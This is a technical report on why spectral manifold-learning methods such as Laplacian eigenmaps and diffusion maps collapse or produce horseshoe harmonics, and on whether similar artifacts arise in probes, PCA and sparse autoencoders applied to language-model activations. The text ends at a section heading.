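# Failures of Spectral Embeddings and Whether They Recur in Probes of AI Representations and Reward Models

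## How spectral embeddings work, and how researchers look for geometry inside AI models

Manifold learning is a field of statistics and machine learning that deals with data in which each observation consists of many numbers but could be described by far fewer. For example, photographs of a turning object each contain thousands of pixel values, but if nothing else changes, a single angle accounts for all the differences between them. Manifold-learning methods try to recover that smaller set of numbers from the observations alone. Spectral embeddings, one family of these methods, build a matrix from the similarities between observations and take the new coordinates from its eigenvectors, the vectors that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. The factor by which the matrix stretches or shrinks an eigenvector is its eigenvalue.

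Spectral embeddings can fail on very simple shapes, and statisticians have studied the reasons since the 2000s. More recently, researchers have begun to look for low-dimensional shapes inside trained AI models, often with the same mathematics, so the known failures may recur there.

### Manifolds, intrinsic dimension and charts

A sheet of paper 60 units long and 10 units wide can be rolled up loosely so that its layers do not touch. The rolled shape is a standard example called the "swiss roll", and *Diffusion Maps is not Dimensionality Reduction* (Candanedo and Patiño, 2026) uses a sheet with these proportions as a test case. Locating a point on the roll takes three numbers, one for each dimension of space, but a point that must stay on the paper can move in only two independent directions, along the length and across the width.

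The rolled sheet is a manifold, which is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional analogue that looks flat at small scale. Its intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a point can move along it, is 2. A chart labels each point of a manifold with as many coordinates as the manifold has dimensions. The obvious chart for the sheet gives each point's position along the length and across the width, and finding it amounts to unrolling the paper.

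The same idea applies to data that nobody can picture. Meila and Zhang (2023), in their survey *Manifold learning*, give the example of the ethanol molecule. It has nine atoms, so recording their positions takes 27 numbers. Most of the variation comes from the rotation of two groups of atoms, so the recorded configurations lie near a two-dimensional surface shaped like a torus, or ring doughnut. A torus, like a sphere, needs at least two charts to cover it. Charts are also not unique, because any smooth and reversible change of variables produces another one. Two methods can therefore give different coordinates for the same data and both be correct.

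Straight-line distance is misleading on a rolled sheet of paper because two points on adjacent layers are close together in space but far apart along the paper. Spectral methods therefore rely only on short distances, over which the manifold is nearly flat, and combine many of these local measurements into global coordinates.

### Laplacian eigenmaps, step by step

Laplacian eigenmaps, which Mikhail Belkin and Partha Niyogi introduced in 2003, are the simplest method to follow in detail. In the account of Meila and Zhang, the procedure runs as follows:

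1. Connect each data point to its neighbours, either the k nearest points or all points within a chosen radius. The result is a neighbourhood graph.
2. Give each connection a weight that falls with distance, usually K_ij = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖²/h²), where h sets the scale. Points that are not neighbours get a weight of zero.
3. Build the graph Laplacian L = D − K, where D is a diagonal matrix that holds the sum of each point's weights.
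4. Compute the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues, discard the constant one, and keep the next m. The j-th entries of these m eigenvectors are the new coordinates of point j.

Variants of the method rescale L before the last step. Diffusion maps, a closely related method, use a rescaling that corrects for uneven sampling, which would otherwise bias the eigenvectors.

Spectral embeddings use the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues because these vary most slowly across the graph. If f assigns one number to every point, then fᵀLf equals the sum, over all connections, of K_ij(f_i − f_j)², which is small when neighbours receive similar numbers. A constant f makes this sum exactly zero but does not distinguish any point from any other, so the method discards it. Each further eigenvector, or mode, has the smallest possible sum among unit-length vectors orthogonal to all the earlier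 ones.

In a path of four points, each connected to the next with weight 1, the end points have one neighbour each and the inner points have two, so the rows of L are (1, −1, 0, 0), (−1, 2, −1, 0), (0, −1, 2, −1) and (0, 0, −1, 1). The path looks the same from either end, so every eigenvector has the form (a, b, b, a) or (a, b, −b, −a).

For (a, b, −b, −a), the first two rows give a − b = λa and −a + 3b = λb. Eliminating a and b leaves λ² − 4λ + 2 = 0, with solutions 2 − √2 and 2 + √2. For (a, b, b, a), the rows give a − b = λa and −a + b = λb, so λ is 0 or 2. After scaling to unit length, the four modes are:

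| Eigenvalue | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.586 | 0.653 | 0.271 | −0.271 | −0.653 |
| 2 | 0.500 | −0.500 | −0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3.414 | 0.271 | −0.653 | 0.653 | −0.271 |

The mode with eigenvalue 0.586 puts the points in their correct order, so it is a chart of the path. The points are evenly spaced along the path, but the gaps between their coordinates are 0.38, 0.54 and 0.38, so the coordinate is compressed towards both ends.

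The mode with eigenvalue 2 is high at both ends of the path and low in the middle. It adds no new direction, since a path has only one, and can be computed exactly from the previous mode by squaring that mode's values, subtracting their average of 0.25, and rescaling the result to unit length. Such a mode is called a harmonic, meaning a higher-frequency function of a coordinate that an earlier mode already encodes. An embedding with two coordinates would place the four points on a parabola. This does no harm on a path, but on a surface a harmonic can take the place of a coordinate that the user needed.

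### The S-curve test

Several other methods, including locally linear embedding, Hessian eigenmaps and local tangent space alignment (LTSA), also minimize a quadratic expression, like the sum of squared differences above, under a constraint on the size of the coordinates. *Manifold Learning: The Price of Normalization* (Goldberg, Zakai and colleagues, 2008) analyses this class and proves conditions that a manifold must meet for these methods to succeed. *Manifold Learning via Manifold Deflation* (Ting and Jordan, 2020) contains a short demonstration of what happens in practice.

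Ting and Jordan started from a 3 by 1 rectangle and bent each half into a half-cylinder to form an S in three dimensions. Bending does not stretch the sheet, so the correct embedding is the flat rectangle. They sampled 3,000 points and connected each one to its 15 nearest neighbours. To make the task harder, they cut out a rectangular hole, which removed about 12% of the points, and added noise to the positions. They drew the noise uniformly from a cube of half-width 0.1, so no point moved more than a tenth of the rectangle's width along any axis.

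Laplacian eigenmaps lost the two-dimensional structure even without these complications. LTSA fits a flat plane to each neighbourhood and then aligns the planes. With a little noise, it behaved like Laplacian eigenmaps, even though Ting and Jordan had set its intrinsic dimension to the correct value of 2. Methods that skip eigenvectors or penalize redundant ones also gave poor embeddings and could not handle the hole. With both the hole and the noise, no pair of the first five non-constant eigenvectors of Laplacian eigenmaps produced a good embedding, so choosing better among those five would not have helped. Ting and Jordan's own method, manifold deflation, removes each recovered direction before computing the next. They report that it was the only method to preserve two dimensions when there was a hole or noise.

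This evidence is limited because it consists of plots without an error score and comes from researchers who were proposing a competing method. The verdict on LTSA also needs qualifying because, according to the same paper, on noise-free data LTSA avoids boundary bias and does not assume a shape without holes. Still, the S-curve is among the easiest curved surfaces to handle, so failures on it are hard to blame on difficult data.

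Ting and Jordan trace these failures to four sources. Repeated eigendirections occur when the data extend much further in one direction than another, so several leading modes encode the long direction and miss the short one. Noise moves points off the manifold, so within a small neighbourhood the manifold's directions no longer stand out from random ones. Boundary bias distorts the recovered coordinates near the edge of the data because Laplacian eigenmaps force every mode to level off there, as on the four-point path. Holes, which are regions missing from the interior of the manifold or the sample, can change the embedding dramatically.

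### Activations and the concepts they encode

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector, typically with thousands of entries, that the model computes for a given token at a given layer. To study a model's geometry, researchers feed it many texts, record the activations, and treat each one as a point in a high-dimensional space.

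Researchers look for representation manifolds, which are sets of points in activation space that encode the values of one continuous concept, such as years. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) describes such a manifold as the image of a continuous map that sends different values of the concept to different points. A range of values becomes a curve, a cycle becomes a loop, and a two-dimensional region becomes a sheet. *Symmetries in language statistics shape the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) treats calendar months as an example of a loop and historical years as an example of an open curve.

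The curve is one-dimensional but may bend through many more dimensions. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) report in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that a language model's running count of characters lies on a manifold of intrinsic dimension 1 that "ripples" within a larger subspace. "Manifold" has a looser meaning here than in statistics. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe its use in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* as partly convention and "partly hope", and leave open whether real representations meet the strict definition.

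The main complication is superposition, the hypothesis that a model adds the representations of different concepts in one vector. If this is right, the activation for a song title combines representations of the release year, artist, genre, language and much else, so activations for different years would not lie on a clean curve even if the model's representation of the year did.

### Probes, PCA, sparse autoencoders and reward models

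A linear probe is a linear function, w·x + b, that researchers fit to predict a labelled property from a model's activations x. For example, Modell took the names of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020 and recorded Llama 2-7b's activations at the last token of each name. A probe fitted to half of these works can predict the release years of the other half, and its accuracy there measures how well a linear function can recover the year from the activations.

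Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. These directions are the leading eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and projecting the points onto two or three of them produces a picture. Bhalla and colleagues did this for layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using sentence templates in which only an age, temperature, day or colour changed, and the points formed smooth, often curved shapes. But PCA cannot unroll a sheet, because it only projects the points onto a flat subspace.

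A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Training reduces the reconstruction error while penalizing or limiting the number of active directions. Researchers then inspect the texts that activate each direction, hoping that it corresponds to one recognizable concept.

A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train other models towards answers that people prefer. They usually build a reward model by replacing the final layer of a language model with a reward head, a linear layer that turns the activation into a single number. They typically train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. The reward head has the same form as a linear probe, but developers train it together with the rest of the network, whereas researchers fit a probe to a model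 whose weights stay fixed.

### Eigenproblems and labels

Whether the failures seen on the S-curve can carry over to another method depends first on what that method computes. Laplacian eigenmaps and PCA solve an eigenproblem and rank the solutions by eigenvalue, without any information about what the points mean. A linear probe is trained to predict a label, so it can use a direction that helps the prediction even if the data vary little along it.

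Candanedo and Patiño show the difference on a swiss roll, a shape whose chart is known. They computed up to 1,024 diffusion-map modes and fitted a linear function from the modes to the true length and width, which amounts to a linear probe with the correct chart as its labels. With only the first few modes, the reconstruction of the sheet was poor. The error fell steadily as they added modes, and eventually dropped below that of two other methods, Isomap and UMAP. The modes therefore contained the chart, but finding the right combination required labels, which an analyst of new data with an unknown chart doesn't have.

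Some researchers have applied spectral methods directly to AI models. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) applied Isomap to representations of emotions in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Isomap estimates distances along the manifold from the shortest paths through a neighbourhood graph, then solves an eigenproblem to find coordinates that preserve them. In a separate analysis of the distances between emotions, they found that the eigenvalues were generally spread out, which does not indicate a clear low dimension. In 16 of the 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B, however, the first eigenvalue was significantly separated from the rest, which they interpreted as a dominant axis resembling valence, from unpleasant to pleasant. *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (2026) connects the activations of a vision-language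 model to Laplacian eigenmaps and uses the Laplacian's measure of smoothness as a penalty on them.

Many other analyses use both labels and an eigenproblem. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports both fitted probes and a PCA, but the PCA also depends on labels because its input is the average activation for each value of an ordered quantity. Modell's Manifold Probe goes further. An ordinary probe predicts the year itself, whereas the Manifold Probe also learns which smooth functions of the year can best be predicted from the activations. It needs a label for every activation, and its solution consists of the eigenvectors of a generalized eigenvalue problem, which has a matrix on each side.

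Labels can also enter after the fact. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAxBench*, compared ten methods for locating concepts such as animals, countries and years in four language models. They class sparse autoencoders as unsupervised, because training uses general text without labels, but they then needed examples with and without the concept to decide which of the learned directions to keep. Taken together, the methods divide as follows:

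| Method | Solves an eigenproblem | Use of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Laplacian eigenmaps, Isomap | Yes, on a matrix derived from a neighbourhood graph | None |
| PCA of individual activations | Yes, on their covariance | None |
| PCA of averages per value | Yes, on the covariance of the averages | To form the averages |
| Manifold Probe | Yes, a generalized one | Throughout the fit |
| Linear probe | No | As the target of the prediction |
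| Sparse autoencoder | No | None in training, sometimes for selecting directions |

No study appears to have tested the four failures together on a trained model's representations. This report therefore compares the S-curve with AI models by combining analyses of spectral methods on shapes with known charts and separate studies of AI models done for other purposes.

Two studies come close in method. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) covers 141 hypotheses about the geometry of models trained on biological data, and checks positive results against null controls, in which the structure of interest is absent. At least 15 hypotheses showed large effects that vanished under the strictest controls. For one pair of hypotheses about curvature, all 24 comparisons were positive, but the effect did not survive in any of the six data splits. Such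 controls can expose a pattern that arises without real structure, but they do not show whether noise, boundary bias or a hole caused it.

Bhalla and colleagues used the opposite check, a planted control, which tests whether a method recovers a known structure that researchers have inserted. They mixed several known manifolds in a 128-dimensional space and trained sparse autoencoders with 512 directions on the mixtures. Recovery peaked when about four directions were active at a time. The test resembles the S-curve test for spectral embeddings, with superposition added, but they ran it only on sparse autoencoders.

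## Why several coordinates can encode the same direction

Repeated eigendirections occur even on a flat box with unlimited, noise-free data. Ting and Jordan use a box with sides 9π, 3π and π, where every mode has an exact formula.

### The modes of a box

When the points fill the box evenly and the neighbourhoods are small, the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian approximate functions f that level off at every face of the box and satisfy

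−(∂²f/∂x₁² + ∂²f/∂x₂² + ∂²f/∂x₃²) = λf.

This splits into one equation per side. Along a side of length bπ, the solutions of −f″ = λf are sines and cosines. Zero slope at the start of the side rules out the sines, and zero slope at the end leaves only cos(jx/b) for whole numbers j, with λ = (j/b)². The modes of the box are products of these cosines:

cos(jx₁/9) · cos(kx₂/3) · cos(lx₃), with eigenvalue (j/9)² + (k/3)² + l².

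After the constant mode, the list begins as follows:

| Position | Mode | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cos(x₁/9) | 1/81 |
| 2 | cos(2x₁/9) | 4/81 |
| 3 and 4 | cos(x₁/3) and cos(x₂/3) | 9/81 = 1/9 |
| 5 | cos(x₁/9) · cos(x₂/3) | 10/81 |
| 6 | cos(2x₁/9) · cos(x₂/3) | 13/81 |
| 7 | cos(4x₁/9) | 16/81 |

An embedding with two coordinates would use the first two modes, which both depend only on the longest side. Only these two are certain to be functions of x₁ alone, although Ting and Jordan write that the first three coordinates are. Because cos(x₁/3) and cos(x₂/3) share the eigenvalue 1/9, an eigensolver can return any linear combination of them as the third. The rectangle behind Ting and Jordan's S-curve has the same 3 to 1 proportions as the two longer sides here, which explains why Laplacian eigenmaps lost the S-curve's width even on clean data.

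The shortest side appears much later. The first mode that involves it, cos(x₃), has eigenvalue 1, so every mode with l = 0 and j² + 9k² < 81 comes earlier. There are 24 such modes: 8 with k = 0 (j from 1 to 8), 9 with k = 1 (j from 0 to 8) and 7 with k = 2 (j from 0 to 6). Ting and Jordan mention only that the first 17 modes leave out x₃, which is true but understates the delay. Their figure happens to be the count without the seven modes in which k = 2. cos(x₃) also shares its eigenvalue with cos(x₁) and cos(x₂), so the three tie for position 25.

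On a flat strip, the first coordinate that encodes the width appears at a position roughly equal to the length divided by the width. In a three-dimensional box, the delay before the shortest side appears grows much faster, because products of the two longer directions also come before it. Doubling the two longer sides of the box raises the number of earlier coordinates from 24 to 92.

The order of the modes therefore reflects length, which may have nothing to do with importance. Beier, Pirker-Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction with Diffusion Maps in Practice*, show this on a swiss roll of 3,000 points. By their formula the sheet is about 89 units long and 21 wide, a ratio of 4.3, and the width appeared only in the fifth component. They then rescaled the width:

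- When its range was a fifth of the length's, the embedding showed only the length.
- When the two ranges were equal, the first two components encoded length and width.
- When its range was five times the length's, the first component encoded the width and the length disappeared from the leading components.

Adding noisy copies of the width variable had a similar effect. With four copies, the width moved up to the second component, and with more copies it displaced the length. An analyst can thus change which direction seems to matter most by rescaling variables or recording the same quantity several times.

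### The horseshoe

The harmonics along a strip give the same parabola as the four-point path, however wide the strip is. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the second cosine equals 2ψ₁² − 1, where ψ₁ is the first cosine. The third is 4ψ₁³ − 3ψ₁, and the later ones are higher-degree polynomials in ψ₁.

Statisticians knew such curves long before Laplacian eigenmaps, and usually call them horseshoes. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) analyzed 669 roll-call votes from the 2005 US House of Representatives, using the 401 members who had voted on at least 90% of them. The distance between two members was roughly the share of votes on which they disagreed. Because this measure is most meaningful for members who vote alike, they replaced each distance d with 1 − exp(−d), which is close to d when d is small and flattens out when d is large.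 They then applied multidimensional scaling, which uses an eigenproblem to find coordinates that reproduce a table of distances. The three-dimensional plot showed two horseshoes, one for each party.

To explain the shape, they analysed an idealized group of legislators spaced evenly along a line from left to right. If the distances were exact, multidimensional scaling would return the line. With the flattened distances, the first two coordinates are approximately sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½)), where x is the position on the line from 0 to 1. Plotting these coordinates against each other gives a horseshoe, and the legislators keep their order along it.

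The first coordinate here is a sine that peaks just before the end of the line, so the tips of the horseshoe turn inwards and some values of the first coordinate correspond to two values of the second. Diaconis and colleagues point out that the second coordinate is therefore not a quadratic function of the first, "as is sometimes claimed". The quadratic relation is exact for the cosine modes of a strip, but other ways of weighting distances give only a similar shape.

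A horseshoe is ambiguous evidence because both a line and a long strip produce one. Meila and Zhang treat it as a possible sign that a dimension has collapsed. In their example, plotting the first two diffusion-map eigenvectors of galaxy spectra produced a horseshoe, but choosing a different second eigenvector spread the same data over a surface. The voting data may also have more structure than a single ordering. Two Republicans each took the liberal side on 3 of 20 key votes, but never on the same ones, and the method placed them far apart, at ranks 248 and 373.

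### How the normalization constraint causes the collapse

Goldberg and colleagues explain the failure without solving for the modes. They trace it to the constraint that Laplacian eigenmaps place on the coordinates while minimizing the squared differences between neighbours. In the simplified form they analyse, each coordinate must have variance 1 and be uncorrelated with the others.

Consider a grid with 2m + 1 columns and 2q + 1 rows, where m > q. To satisfy the constraint, the correct embedding divides the horizontal positions by σ and the vertical ones by τ, where σ² = m(m + 1)/3 and τ² = q(q + 1)/3. The vertical positions have less variance, so τ is smaller than σ and vertical neighbours end up farther apart than horizontal ones. If each inner point has four neighbours, the squared distances to them add up to 2/σ² + 2/τ².

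Goldberg and colleagues compare this with an embedding that discards the rows by shrinking each column to a point. Its first coordinate is the horizontal position, and its second is a folded copy of that position, proportional to its distance from the middle column. The original is antisymmetric about the middle and the folded copy is symmetric, so the two are uncorrelated. Both therefore satisfy the constraint, even though the second can be computed from the first. Each inner point adds 2/σ² + 8/ρ² to the objective, where ρ is the scale that gives the folded coordinate a variance of 1. Since ρ is slightly larger than σ, the folded embedding has a lower objective value than the correct grid whenever m/q is greater than 2.

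A small change in the grid's proportions can switch which embedding has the lower cost. On a grid of 81 by 41 points, these formulas give a cost of 0.0179 for the correct embedding and 0.0183 for the fold. Removing two rows raises the cost of the correct embedding to 0.0194 but doesn't change the cost of the fold. Goldberg and colleagues ran Laplacian eigenmaps and diffusion maps on both grids and on random samples from rectangles of the same proportions, and the output changed abruptly from a sheet to a nearly one-dimensional curve.

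The folded embedding only proves that the correct one does not minimise the objective. The actual minimiser is smoother and has a cosine harmonic in place of the fold, but the exact modes of a strip give the same threshold of 2. More data does not help, because the result holds in the limit of infinitely many points for any number of neighbours, as long as each neighbourhood remains a small part of the sample.

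LTSA, Hessian eigenmaps and locally linear embedding have some protection against collapse, because their objective is zero on a flat, noise-free grid. But Goldberg and colleagues found that these methods also collapse noisy or curved data that are long enough in one direction. One test used photographs of a globe taken from 30 horizontal and 30 vertical angles. When they kept only 10 of the angles in one direction, all five methods they tested in this class tended to collapse the images towards a curve.

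### Failure as a loss of rank

Goldberg and colleagues count an embedding as successful if it resembles the original sample up to stretching, rotation and similar linear changes. *Selecting the independent coordinates of manifolds with large aspect ratios* (Chen and Meilă, 2019) instead judges an embedding by whether it preserves the number of independent directions. The number of independent directions in which an embedded point can move is the rank of the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the embedding coordinates change when a point moves slightly along the manifold. An embedding of a surface fails where this rank drops below 2.

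For a strip of length W and width H, with positions w and h, the pair cos(πw/W) and cos(2πw/W) has rank 1 everywhere because neither coordinate changes with h. The pair cos(πw/W) and cos(πh/H) has rank 2 throughout the interior. This second pair compresses distances near the edges, but Chen and Meilă count it as a success because each pair of values still identifies one point of the strip. Their criterion distinguishes a distorted direction from a missing one. A user can sometimes correct a distortion afterwards but cannot recover a direction that the coordinates do not contain.

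Rank can also drop in only one place. The pair cos(πw/W) and cos(πw/W) · cos(πh/H) has rank 2 on most of the strip, but both coordinates are zero on the line across the strip halfway along its length. The embedding squeezes that line into a single point, which Chen and Meilă call a knot, and looks like a bow tie. They also describe crossings, where two separate parts of the manifold map to the same point even though each part has the correct rank. Their selection method does not rule out every crossing.

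### Selecting independent eigenvectors

The missing direction usually appears later in the list, so one remedy is to compute extra eigenvectors and skip the harmonics. In support of this approach, Chen and Meilă cite a theorem that a finite number of modes is enough to smoothly embed any closed, connected manifold. The number depends on the manifold's size and curvature and can exceed its intrinsic dimension.

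*On Learning what to Learn* (2024) describes a common test for harmonics. The analyst goes through the eigenvectors in order and tries to predict each one from those before it. A low error marks a harmonic, which the analyst discards, and a high error indicates a new direction. The prediction uses local linear regression, which fits a separate linear function around each point. A single straight line would not detect the first harmonic, because cos 2θ and cos θ are uncorrelated. *Learning the Latent dynamics of Fluid flows from High-Fidelity Numerical Simulations* (2024) applies the same test to simulated flows, because the usual rule of keeping all eigenvectors before a large gap in the eigenvalues can also keep harmonics.

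Chen and Meilă score whole sets of eigenvectors instead. At each data point, they take the independent directions along the manifold and compute how a candidate set of eigenvectors maps them. They scale the resulting vectors to length 1 and measure the volume they span, which is 1 if the vectors are perpendicular and 0 if a direction has collapsed. The set's score is the average logarithm of this volume minus a penalty on the eigenvalues, which favours slowly varying eigenvectors. They always include the first eigenvector and try every combination of the others. With 20 eigenvectors, this means 171 sets of three or 969 sets of four, which is manageable. The user has to supply the intrinsic dimension and the number of coordinates.

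Any such method works only if the list contains suitable eigenvectors, which a finite sample does not guarantee. In the box, cos(x₂/3) has eigenvalue 9/81 and the product cos(x₁/9) · cos(x₂/3) has 10/81. These eigenvalues are so close that the slight changes random sampling makes to the matrix can replace their eigenvectors with mixtures of the two.

An equal mixture shows the damage. After scaling both modes to the same average size, their sum is proportional to

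cos(x₂/3) · (1 + √2 cos(x₁/9)).

The bracket is zero three quarters of the way along the longest side. If the embedding uses cos(x₁/9) as its first coordinate and this mixture as its second, it maps every value of x₂ at that position to the same point, which produces a knot. The difference of the two modes gives a knot one quarter of the way along. Both mixtures pass the regression test because neither is predictable from x₁ alone. A score based on rank does not fully solve this either, since Chen and Meilă note that a set can score well if its knots involve only a small fraction of the points. More importantly, recovering cos(x₂/3) requires adding the two mixtures in the right proportions, and selection can only keep or drop an eigenvector.

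### Manifold deflation

Ting and Jordan avoid the choice by changing the eigenproblem after each coordinate. Ordinary eigenvectors have to be orthogonal, which means that their products average to zero over the whole data set. This allows a harmonic, although it changes in the same direction as the first mode at every point. Manifold deflation instead requires each new coordinate to stay constant along the directions in which the earlier ones change. The algorithm runs as follows:

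1. Take the matrix L from any local spectral method, such as Laplacian eigenmaps, and choose a penalty weight λ.
2. Compute the non-constant eigenvector φ_k with the smallest eigenvalue of L + λ(V₁ᵀV₁ + … + V_{k−1}ᵀV_{k−1}). For the first coordinate, the bracket is empty.
3. Estimate a matrix V_k that measures change along φ_k. Applied to any function f, it gives the slope of f against φ_k among each point's neighbours.
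4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the number of coordinates equals the manifold's intrinsic dimension.

On the box, the first round returns cos(x₁/9). The penalty then removes everything that varies with x₁, including the harmonics and the product cos(x₁/9) · cos(x₂/3). The second round therefore returns cos(x₂/3), and the third returns cos(x₃). Three rounds find all three directions, which would otherwise take at least 25 modes. Mixing is less of a problem because each round searches over all functions, including every combination of the original eigenvectors.

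The penalty weight λ needs little tuning. After rescaling the penalty to match the size of L, Ting and Jordan recovered the correct structure of a noisy S-curve with a hole for values of λ from about 0.5 to 500. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, Laplacian eigenmaps produced a group of nearly one-dimensional curves. Manifold deflation spread the footwear over two dimensions, with darker shoes on one side and sandals on the other. High-topped shoes were at the bottom and low ones at the top.

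The proof that V_k converges to the correct slopes assumes that the recovered coordinate never levels off, and covers only points away from the boundary. The coordinates from Laplacian eigenmaps do level off at the boundary, so the theorem does not strictly apply to the version Ting and Jordan tested. The method builds each coordinate on the previous ones, so an error in the first could affect all the rest.

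Other remedies replace the single global eigenproblem. Meila and Zhang describe Low Distortion Local Eigenmaps, which divides the manifold into patches and selects eigenvectors separately for each. UMAP pulls neighbours together and pushes other points apart in repeated small steps. It is less prone to collapse, but can still collapse because it usually starts from a spectral embedding. On a swiss roll seven times as long as it was wide, UMAP's output contained a horseshoe, two clusters and a thin thread between them, none of which existed in the data.

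### A swiss roll with a known chart

The swiss-roll experiment of Candanedo and Patiño shows that the leading modes can be far from the correct chart. For their 60 by 10 sheet, the formula for a strip predicts that five modes depend only on the length before one encodes the width, and that the first width mode then ties with the sixth length mode.

Their plots agree with this prediction. When they plotted the first mode against each of the next ten, the earliest pairs formed curves, and only certain later pairs covered an area. They single out mode 5, the sixth mode, since they count from zero.

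In their linear fit to the true length and width, which they call an oracle readout, Isomap reached a low error with very few dimensions and then barely improved, because its shortest-path distances are only approximate. UMAP improved more gradually, and diffusion maps needed many modes to overtake both.

Isomap's first few coordinates do well because it uses long distances as well as short ones and does not force its coordinates to have equal variance. On a flat sheet with exact distances, its eigenproblem has only two non-zero eigenvalues, one for length and one for width, so it produces no harmonics.

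The accurate reconstruction from diffusion maps is a weighted sum of many modes, but the formula for a strip suggests that they contribute unequally. On an ideal strip, the first mode along the length accounts for 98.6% of the variance in length, and the first mode along the width accounts for the same share of the variance in width. These two modes should therefore capture most of the chart, although the width mode is not second in the list. The higher odd harmonics supply the remaining 1.4% by straightening a coordinate that the first mode compresses at both ends, so a harmonic that is useless as a second coordinate can still improve a linear readout.

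For data without a known chart, Candanedo and Patiño suggest looking for pairs of modes whose plot fills an area. They warn that such a pair can still fold the sheet onto itself or distort it badly, so they recommend checking the pair's Jacobian or reconstruction error.

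## Harmonics in language-model representations

PCA of a language model's activations often produces curves like those from Laplacian eigenmaps on a strip. When researchers plot the first two components for a series of years, the points form a horseshoe, and later components oscillate faster. On a strip, the horseshoe comes from the eigenproblem the analyst solves. The horseshoe in activations could have the same origin, or the activations themselves could lie along a curve.

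If the activations for successive years lay exactly on a straight line, PCA would put all the variance in one component, while Laplacian eigenmaps would return a full series of harmonics, as they did for the four-point path. PCA only projects the points, so it cannot bend a straight line. A smooth curve in a PCA plot therefore means that the activations themselves bend through more than one dimension. It is harder to say whether the curve's shape reveals anything about the model, because very different data produce the same shape.

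### Oscillations in smooth data

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a random walk, a path in which every step goes in a random direction. For a walk of n steps, the k-th component at step t is proportional to cos(πkt/n). The first component falls steadily throughout the walk, while the second falls and then rises. Plotted against each other, they trace the same parabola as the four-point path. Other pairs trace Lissajous curves, the looping figures made by two coordinates oscillating at different rates. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely.

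These cosines depend only on the distances between positions. Because the steps are independent, the average squared distance between two positions grows in proportion to the number of steps between them. Any data with this property have the same components. The kth component's variance is proportional to 1/k², so the first holds 61% of the total variance and the second 15%. An analyst who sees the second component reverse halfway through could easily mistake the reversal for an event, even though nothing in the walk oscillates.

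Shinn named this problem in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), which deals with recordings of brain activity. In a commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording explain that PCA returns oscillating components for signals that vary smoothly in time or space. Many different signals look alike once only their slow variations remain, so similar components do not imply a similar origin. In physics, Park showed in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (2024) that the principal components of systems on a regular grid, with the same statistics everywhere, correspond to waves that fit the grid.

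The recording procedure can also produce an extra component, as an appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows. If every neuron follows the same bell-shaped signal z(t), multiplied by its own constant, the responses vary along a single direction. But if researchers record the neurons in separate sessions, each response shifts by a small time τ, and z(t + τ) is approximately z(t) + τz′(t). PCA then finds a second component shaped like the slope z′(t), although the neurons encode only one signal. This explanation does not apply to language models, because researchers record all the entries of an activation in a single run, so if different entries peak at slightly different years, the shift comes from the model.

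Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, had to deal with phantom oscillations in AI models. They trained 24 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to infer a linear rule from a few examples and predict the next output. The models differed in how many rules their training data contained. They saved 2,203 checkpoints of each model and ran a single PCA on the predictions of every checkpoint from all 24 models. In the plane of the first two components, which accounted for 27.5% of the variance, some models first moved towards a general method that works for any linear rule, then turned towards a solution specialized to the rules in their training data.

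Carroll and colleagues warn that such a turning point may have no meaningful cause and needs independent evidence. They accept their own because each model's error on new rules reached its minimum at about the time the second component turned. They also found that evenly spaced checkpoints gave noticeably different curves from logarithmically spaced ones, so part of the shape depended on how they sampled the training run.

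The warning applies less strongly to a concept such as the year. Successive checkpoints of a training run are bound to resemble each other, but a model need not give 1950 and 1951 similar activations. PCA also ignores the order of the data, so shuffling the years would not change the components. If the model represented each year with an unrelated vector, a plot coloured by year would show scattered colours. A smooth curve is evidence that neighbouring years have similar activations. Its sinusoidal shape adds little further evidence, because almost any smooth decline in similarity as years get further apart would produce it.

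### How word co-occurrence produces harmonics

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain where this similarity could come from. They begin with word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word based on the words that appear near it. For words i and j, let P_ij be the probability that they occur close together, and let P_i and P_j be their individual frequencies. The quantity

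M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / ½(P_ij + P_iP_j)

is positive when the words occur together more often than chance would produce. Training methods such as word2vec approximately find vectors whose inner products reproduce M. The principal components for a group of words are then the eigenvectors of that group's part of M, after centring.

Their main assumption is that M_ij depends only on the distance between two words on some scale. March and May, for example, should be as strongly associated as June and August. They place the words on a scale from −1 to 1 and find that an exponential kernel, C(d) = exp(−d/σ), describes both months and years well in English Wikipedia. The parameter σ sets how quickly the association weakens with distance. If σ = 1, the association falls by a factor of e over half the range, or 50 years for a century. For months, they add up the contributions from successive years,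 because a mention of January near April can refer to the January before or after.

#### Closed scales

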